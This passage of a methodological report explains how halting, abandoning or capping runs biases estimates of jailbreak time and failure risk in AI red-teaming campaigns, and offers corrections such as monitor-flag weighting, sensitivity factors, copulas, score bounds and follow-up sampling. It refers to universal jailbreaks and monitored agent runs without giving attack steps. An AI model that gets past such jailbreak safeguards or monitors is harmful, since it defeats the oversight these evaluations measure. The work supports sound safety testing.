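Chance could also account for much of the difference. If each figure came from a single search and the hourly probability of success were constant, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two systems' average times would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. That range suggests an improvement but gives very little idea of its size.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so no system's testing ended without one. It doesn't report whether individual testers gave up, or whether the seven hours include time spent by any who did.

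Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a censored search, and it can be compared with the institute's times only if we know how many hours the testers spent.

### Testers who give up

Leaving out the testers who gave up makes strong models look weaker. In the example below, an expert needs two hours on average to break one model and 20 hours to break the other, and the chance of success for each model stays constant over time. Testers who haven't succeeded after eight hours give up.

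| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True average time to a jailbreak | 2.0 hours | 20.0 hours |
| Testers who succeed within eight hours | 98% | 33% |
| Average time among those who succeed | 1.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 2.0 hours | 20.0 hours |

Averaging only the successful searches makes a tenfold difference between the models look twofold. Dividing the total hours worked by the number of successes recovers the true averages, because the total includes the eight hours worked by each tester who gave up. This works here because the chance of success is constant and everyone who gives up does so after eight hours.

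However, testers don't all stop at the same time, and they give up when they are stuck. Suppose half of the testers working on a model have a promising idea and would need 10 hours on average to break it, while the other half are on the wrong track and would need 100. If everyone carried on, the median time to success would be about 18 hours. If those on the wrong track quit after four hours, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median falls to about nine hours, which makes the model look about twice as easy to break as it is.

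The estimate can also be too low. Suppose an organisation moves the faster half of its testers to a more urgent project after four hours. The estimated chance of a jailbreak within 20 hours is then 31%, against a true 52%. In the previous case, where the slower half quit, the estimate would have been 84%. The hours and outcomes don't show which kind of tester left, so the organisation has to record why each person stopped.

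Stopping because of tiredness does less harm if it is unrelated to how the search is going, but a tired tester with a promising lead will probably stay longer than one without. Fixed shifts avoid this problem if nobody can leave early or stay late. A cheaper option is to choose some of the abandoned searches at random and give each to a colleague. The colleague should start from the first tester's notes, and both testers' hours should be added together. Counting only the colleague's hours would make a success that took both testers' work look like a quick one.

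## How large the error is and what can be recovered

To measure the error in a score, researchers need to know when the censored subjects would have had the event. Real records don't contain these times, so several research groups have simulated them or drawn complete sets of times from models fitted to real records. None of the groups used AI evaluations, and their subjects are artificial or modelled on patients, customers and employees. The results therefore show what kinds of error to expect, but not how large the error would be in a campaign of agent runs.

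### Errors in simulated data

These studies use Kendall's tau to measure the dependence between when a run would fail and when the tester would stop it. A pair of runs agrees if the run that would fail first is also the one that the tester would stop first. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs agree. Tau is positive when an operator halts runs that are about to fail, and negative when a red-teamer abandons runs that seem unlikely to fail.

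In *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring*, Foomani, Cooper and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 subjects and raised the dependence (tau) from 0.01 to 0.8. They scored the model that had generated the data, so its forecasts were correct. Its Brier score stayed between 0.072 and 0.076 with complete data but rose from 0.086 to 0.105 with censored data, so the same correct forecasts looked steadily worse as dependence increased. Dependence explains only part of the gap between the two scores, which was already 0.014 when tau was almost zero and grew to 0.031.

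They also calculated the concordance index, the share of pairs that a forecaster puts in the right order. It was accurate to within 0.004 up to a tau of 0.4, but at 0.8 it was 0.687 instead of 0.613. The censoring made the forecasts look better on this index, although it had made them look worse on the other score.

*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) varies both tau and the share of subjects censored. It uses the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over a period, weighted in the usual way with one Kaplan–Meier estimate for all subjects. The forecasts are again correct, with a true score of about 0.153 throughout. The table gives the average error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 subjects each.

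| Kendall's tau | 10% censored | 30% censored | 50% censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.0052 | −0.0106 | −0.0072 |
| −0.3 | −0.0026 | −0.0040 | −0.0043 |
| 0 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 0.3 | −0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| 0.6 | −0.0047 | −0.0057 | −0.0015 |

The largest error is modest, making the score about 7% too good, but a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. In the setting with this error, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score in 64% of samples of 250 subjects but only 12% of samples of 1,000, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

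The table does not provide a simple correction. At a tau of 0.6, the error is smaller when half the subjects are censored than when a tenth are. Most of the errors are also in the opposite direction from those Foomani and colleagues found for the Brier score.

Rankings were more reliable than the scores themselves. When Komiyama and Matsuda compared the correct forecast with one that was too pessimistic, the weighted score nearly always ranked the correct one higher. But at a tau of 0.6 and with 1,000 subjects, the confidence interval for the difference between the two contained the true value only 7% of the time.

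In those simulations the forecaster already knew the truth. When a forecaster has to learn from censored data, the forecasts themselves can also get worse, as Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position*. They trained a standard survival model on simulated data in which roughly 70% of subjects were censored. Its true integrated Brier score worsened from 0.084, when the recorded features explained the censoring, to 0.245 at a tau of 0.75. The scores calculated from censored data also became less accurate, and could improve while the model got worse. Lillelund and colleagues also reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used scores that didn't fit their stated aims, often without stating their assumptions about censoring.

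Errors in AI evaluations could be much larger than the ones in the table. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, halting at the first alert would have turned a failure rate of 63% into an estimate of at most 33%.

### Weighting by the recorded warning

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, half fragile and half robust, the true risk of failure by attempt 2 is 20.0%. If an operator halts 200 of the 400 fragile prompts that survive the first attempt, the Kaplan–Meier estimate falls to 17.4%.

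Suppose a monitor flagged all 400 of those fragile prompts, and the operator randomly chose which 200 to halt. Each flagged prompt that continued then stands for two. On attempt 2, 40 of these fail and count as 80 failures. Adding the 110 failures on the first attempt and the 9.8 among unflagged prompts gives 199.8 in 1,000, or 20.0%.

This works even if the monitor is inaccurate. If it had also flagged 100 robust prompts, and the operator had halted half of all the flagged prompts at random, counting each remaining flagged prompt twice would still give the right answer. But the operator must not have used any information beyond the flag. Suppose half of the flagged prompts have a 30% chance of failing next and half have a 10% chance, and the operator reads the answers and halts 150 of the first kind and 50 of the second. Weighting by the flag now gives 18.0%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would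 be 16.1%, so the weighting corrects only about half of the error.

If the operator halts every flagged prompt, no flagged prompts are left to weight, so the estimate stays at 12.8% even if the tester recorded the flags carefully.

### Worst cases and a sensitivity factor

A tester who knows nothing about the halted prompts can still work out the possible range for the risk of failure by attempt 2. There were 159.8 observed failures by then. The risk is 16.0% if none of the 200 halted prompts would have failed on attempt 2, and 36.0% if all of them would have. Komiyama and Matsuda trace such bounds on survival curves to a 1976 paper by Peterson.

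The width of the range equals the share of prompts that the operator halted, so it would still be 20 points with a million prompts. The middle of the range isn't necessarily the best guess. By attempt 10, the bounds are 36.5% and 56.5%, and the true risk of 53.8% is near the top. If the operator had halted every flagged prompt, the bounds at attempt 2 would be 12.0% and 52.0%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

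Few people would believe either extreme. A more useful calculation sets the hazard of the halted prompts at $k$ times the hazard observed among those that continued. The observed hazard at attempt 2 was 0.0722 and the operator halted a fifth of all prompts, so

$$\text{risk}(k)=0.1598+0.2\times0.0722\,k$$

| $k$ | Estimated risk by attempt 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | No halted prompt would have failed |
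| 1 | 17.4% | Non-informative censoring |
| 1.4 | 18.0% | |
| 2 | 18.9% | |
| 2.77 | 20.0% | The truth in this example |
| 5 | 23.2% | |
| 13.9 | 36.0% | Every halted prompt would have failed |

If a company's limit for release is 18%, the model passes under the usual assumption but fails if the halted prompts were more than 1.4 times as risky as the others. An operator with any skill at spotting trouble will halt prompts riskier than that, so the 17.4% estimate is weak grounds for release.

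$k$ is below 1 for a red-teamer who drops unpromising attempts. If the tester had abandoned half of the surviving robust prompts instead, the correct value would have been about 0.15.

The tester still has to decide which values of $k$ are plausible, and the best guide is a monitor's record on runs that nobody halted. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, about 67 of the 77 conversations with an early alert failed, compared with 21 of the other 63, so the flagged conversations were about 2.6 times as likely to fail. This ratio compares whole conversations, not hazards at a given turn, and failure in that study meant a wrong answer. It would be reasonable only as a starting point for a similar monitor.

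One value of $k$ may not suit every step. In the 1,000 prompts, the correct value rises from 2.8 at attempt 2 to 6.0 at attempt 10. The halted prompts are all fragile, so their hazard stays at 0.20, while the group that continued becomes safer as its fragile prompts fail and drop out. A tester who extrapolates with a constant $k$ of 2.8 would therefore underestimate the halted prompts' later risk.

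### Assuming a copula

Statisticians have a more elaborate way to make the same kind of assumption. A copula is a formula that joins two separate distributions, here those of failure times and stopping times, into a joint distribution with a chosen strength of dependence. Given a copula, the copula-graphic estimator works out the survival curve from the same counts as Kaplan–Meier. For one common family, the Clayton copulas, it is

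$$\hat S(t)=\left[1+\sum_{t_i\le t}\left\{\left(\frac{n_i-d_i}{N}\right)^{-\theta}-\left(\frac{n_i}{N}\right)^{-\theta}\right\}\right]^{-1/\theta}$$

where $d_i$ and $n_i$ are again the failures and the runs under observation at step $t_i$, $N$ is the number of runs at the start, and $\theta$ sets the dependence. Kendall's tau is $\theta/(\theta+2)$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes Kaplan–Meier.

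When $\theta$ = 2, tau is 0.5. On the first attempt, 110 of the 1,000 prompts fail, which contributes 0.89⁻² − 1, or 0.262. On the second, 49.8 of the remaining 690 fail. This lowers the fraction of the original prompts remaining from 0.69 to 0.6402 and contributes 0.6402⁻² − 0.69⁻², or 0.339. Adding 1 to these two terms before rounding gives 1.602. Survival is therefore 1.602 to the power −1/2, or 0.790, and the estimated risk is 21.0%.

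| Assumed tau | Estimated risk by attempt 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% |
| 0.25 | 18.5% |
| 0.42 | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.2% |
| Approaching 1 | 36.0% |

Every row fits the same records equally well. At the limit of perfect dependence, every halted prompt would have failed on its next attempt, so the estimate reaches the upper worst-case bound. A tester who knew that tau was 0.42 could recover the truth, but Tsiatis's result means that nobody can learn tau from the records alone.

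Foomani and colleagues estimated the dependence together with the distributions of event and censoring times, and in simulations their estimates were close to the true values. But the simulated data came from the same type of distribution that their method assumed. With real runs, the tester doesn't know the shape of the failure curve, and a wrong assumption about it can be mistaken for dependence. The tester also has to assume a copula family. Foomani and colleagues note that a Clayton copula makes the dependence strongest at late times, while a Frank copula spreads it more evenly.

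*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* uses the copula-graphic estimator to build a version of the Brier score. For each censored subject, the method calculates the average time at which the event would have happened and treats that as the event time. Subjects censored early count for less because their imputed times are less certain.

Komiyama and Matsuda object that this measures how well a forecast matches the imputed times, not the true ones. For example, if a stopped run has an even chance of failing at step 8 or at step 100, the average is step 54, so a score at step 20 treats the run as certain to survive. However, in most of the simulations in the copula score paper, spreading each subject over its possible event times made the error slightly larger.

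The first test used simulated data and gave the copula score the correct copula. With about half of the subjects censored, the usual weighted score became less accurate as tau increased, while the copula score stayed fairly stable. With tau fixed at 0.5, both scores became less accurate as censoring increased, and the weighted score deteriorated fastest once more than about 80% of subjects were censored.

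They then fitted models of the event and censoring times to 12 real datasets, including records of cancer patients, intensive-care patients and employees who quit. They drew new times from those models so that the true event times were known, and in some tests they hid features that affected both times. The copula score reduced the average error by 12% to 16%, with the largest reduction when only a random quarter of the features remained.

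Most of that improvement came from giving less weight to subjects censored early, not from the copula. Without that weighting, the reduction was only 4% to 8%. The effect also varied widely between datasets. With a random quarter of the features, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.032 on a dataset about blood proteins and mortality, but rose from 0.153 to 0.161 on a breast cancer dataset. Even with the full method, at least five-sixths of the original error remained on average.

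The copula score was worse than the usual weighted score at choosing between forecasting methods. In each of 480 comparisons, the researchers checked whether the three methods a score ranked highest, out of five, included at least two of the true best three. They did in 448 comparisons (93%) for the weighted score and 382 (80%) for the copula score. Choosing three methods at random would succeed 70% of the time. On the intensive-care data, the copula score succeeded in only 13 of 40 comparisons, against 33 for the weighted score.

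So a copula may help when the tester cares about the size of a score, but it's a poor default for ranking forecasters. The paper recommends trying several copula families and strengths of dependence to see whether the conclusion changes. Varying tau in this way serves the same purpose as varying $k$, and $k$ is easier to discuss with someone who watched the runs.

### Bounds on the Brier score

Komiyama and Matsuda's method finds every score compatible with the records, without assuming a copula. It uses the same reasoning as the worst-case bounds on risk.

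Let $\hat S$ be the forecast probability that a run survives past step $t$. A run that survives adds $(1-\hat S)^2$ to the Brier score, and a run that fails adds $\hat S^2$. For a run that somebody stopped before step $t$, either could be right. Taking the smaller value for every stopped run gives the lower bound, and taking the larger value gives the upper bound. The two penalties differ by $|1-2\hat S|$, so the width of the range is

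$$E\big[\mathbb 1\{\text{stopped before } t\}\;|1-2\hat S|\big]$$

In the 1,000 prompts, the operator stopped a fifth of the runs. If the forecast survival is 0.8 for every prompt, the possible scores range from 0.136 to 0.256, a width of 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The true score is 0.160. A forecast of 0.5 would add nothing to the width, because its penalty is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Confident forecasts about stopped runs therefore widen the range most.

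For an integrated score, bounding each step separately could count a stopped run as having failed by step 10 but not by step 15, which is impossible. Komiyama and Matsuda avoid this by giving each stopped run a single failure time for the whole period.

They also use the same failure time for both forecasters in a comparison, which makes a big difference. Suppose one forecaster gives every prompt a 12% risk of failure by attempt 2 and another gives 18%. Calculated separately, their Brier scores could be anywhere from 0.136 to 0.288 and from 0.135 to 0.263. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the comparison looks hopeless. But if a stopped prompt would have failed, it would have failed for both forecasters. If $r$ is the true share of failures, a constant forecast $q$ scores

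$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2$$

and the higher of two forecasts wins whenever $r$ is above their midpoint. Here the midpoint is 15%. The true share is at least 16.0%, so the 18% forecaster wins whatever the halted prompts would have done.

The records can't be used to tell whether a forecast of 17.4% or 20.0% is more accurate, because their midpoint of 18.7% lies within the bounds. The usual weighted score would rank the 17.4% forecast higher, but the 20.0% forecast is closer to the true value. The ranking changes when $k$ reaches about 1.9.

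Komiyama and Matsuda applied their bounds to three real datasets, each with the same three forecasting methods.

| Data | Subjects | Censored before the end of the period | Ranking supported without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until an unemployed person finds a full-time job | 3,343 | 56.3% | No |
| Time until a customer cancels a music subscription | 50,000 | 22.4% | No |
| Time until a borrower repays a mortgage early | 36,115 | 0.4% | Yes |

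For the subscription data, the usual confidence intervals separated all three methods, but the bounds left open which method in each pair was better. The usual ranking may still be right. Komiyama and Matsuda point out that subscriptions were censored on a fixed calendar date, which makes independence more plausible there than in the other two datasets. They deliberately left that argument out of their bounds. A tester who capped every run at 20 steps has an equally good argument for independence and no reason to give it up. The bounds are more useful for stops that nobody can defend as independent.

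### Following up a random sample of stopped runs

Every method so far requires assumptions about the missing outcomes. AI testers can often find these outcomes instead by sending the halted prompt to the same model again, an option doctors don't have when a patient leaves a study.

For the 1,000 prompts, this takes little extra work. The tester picks 50 of the 200 halted prompts at random and makes the second attempt with each. On average 10 fail, and each represents four halted prompts, so they count as 40. Adding the 159.8 failures already observed gives an estimate of 20.0%. As with the abandoned tasks that PROBE could follow up, the operator's reasons for halting no longer matter. Sampling the halted prompts adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points.

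The tester can also choose at random, before halting any runs, which flagged ones to continue. Suppose a rule would otherwise stop all 400 flagged prompts. If a random tenth continue, 8 of those 40 fail on average, and each failure counts as ten, for a total of 80. The standard deviation of the estimated risk is then about 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a risk of 20% from a limit of 18%. Letting half of the flagged prompts continue reduces it to 1.1 points.

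Agents are harder to follow up than prompts. To resume a halted agent, the tester needs the state of its files, accounts and running programs as well as the conversation. The run also has to continue in an environment where unsafe actions can't reach real systems, which rules out open internet access like that in UK AISI's July campaign.

Moving a flagged run into a more restricted environment would make it a different test, as blocking internet access does. It's better to start every run in the contained environment, with realistic stand-ins for outside services, so that a flag changes nothing the agent can see. If some actions are too risky even there, the tester can block them and count the attempt as the failure, as long as every run uses that definition.

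### When the assumption is good enough

Nobody can confirm from the records that censoring is non-informative, so it is usually more useful for a tester to ask whether a violation would matter. Stopping is non-informative enough for a particular score and decision if the decision, or the ranking of forecasters, stays the same under every defensible assumption about the stopped runs.

If someone who knows the monitor thinks the halted prompts among the 1,000 were between one and four times as risky as the rest, the estimated risk is between 17.4% and 21.8%. Whether this range is narrow enough depends on the limit the company has set.

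| Limit on the risk by attempt 2 | Value of $k$ at which the decision changes | Is the assumption good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | None, since the risk is at least 16.0% | Yes, the model fails in every case |
| 18% | 1.4 | No |
| 25% | 6.2 | Yes, if $k$ is at most 4 |
| 40% | None, since the risk is at most 36.0% | Yes, the model passes in every case |

Sampling error adds to this. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is a little over one percentage point, so a result that barely clears the limit at the edge of the range shouldn't be considered settled.

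A weakness of this test is that "defensible" is open to interpretation, so a developer who wants to release a model can always find a narrow range of $k$ that supports the release. Fixing the range before the campaign helps, as does asking somebody with no stake in the release to set it. Publishing the value of $k$ at which the decision changes is more robust, because readers who disagree about how good the operator was can then draw their own conclusions.

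A campaign with several stopping rules needs a separate $k$ for each. If 150 of the 200 stops had been crashes caused by a failing server, it would be reasonable to set $k$ at 1 for those and vary it only for the 50 halts. The number of doubtful stops often matters more than how suspicious each one is. If an operator halts 5 runs in 1,000, the worst-case range is half a percentage point wide, and few decisions will depend on what those runs would have done.

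Halts can affect one use of a campaign's results but not another. In this example, they don't affect the comparison between forecasts of 12% and 18%, but we can't tell whether the model meets an 18% limit without knowing more about the halted prompts.

### What testers need to log

These checks are impossible if the log records only that a run ended at step 7. Testers need to save the following for every run, including those that nobody stopped.

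| Log entry | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Steps, tokens and elapsed time at each turn | To see whether a cap in one unit removed some kinds of run early in another |
| How the run ended, who or what ended it, and whether it had already failed | To separate failures and competing events from censoring |
| The reason for a manual halt, written at the time | To give each stopping rule its own value of $k$ |
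| The monitor's score at every step | To weight runs by the warning, and to find runs that looked equally bad but continued |
| The cap set in advance, and the probability of continuing after a flag | To calculate exact weights |
| Task type, and versions of the model, prompt, monitor and safeguards | To avoid pooling runs that belong to different tests |
| Start time, place in the queue, and the results that testers had seen when they ended the campaign | To check for stops that depended on other runs |
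| A saved state from which the run can resume | To follow up a random sample later |

The monitor's scores are the easiest entry to lose, because software may save a score only when it triggers an alert. For agents, the saved state takes the most storage. If storage is limited, the tester can keep it only for runs that somebody halts, since their outcomes are missing.
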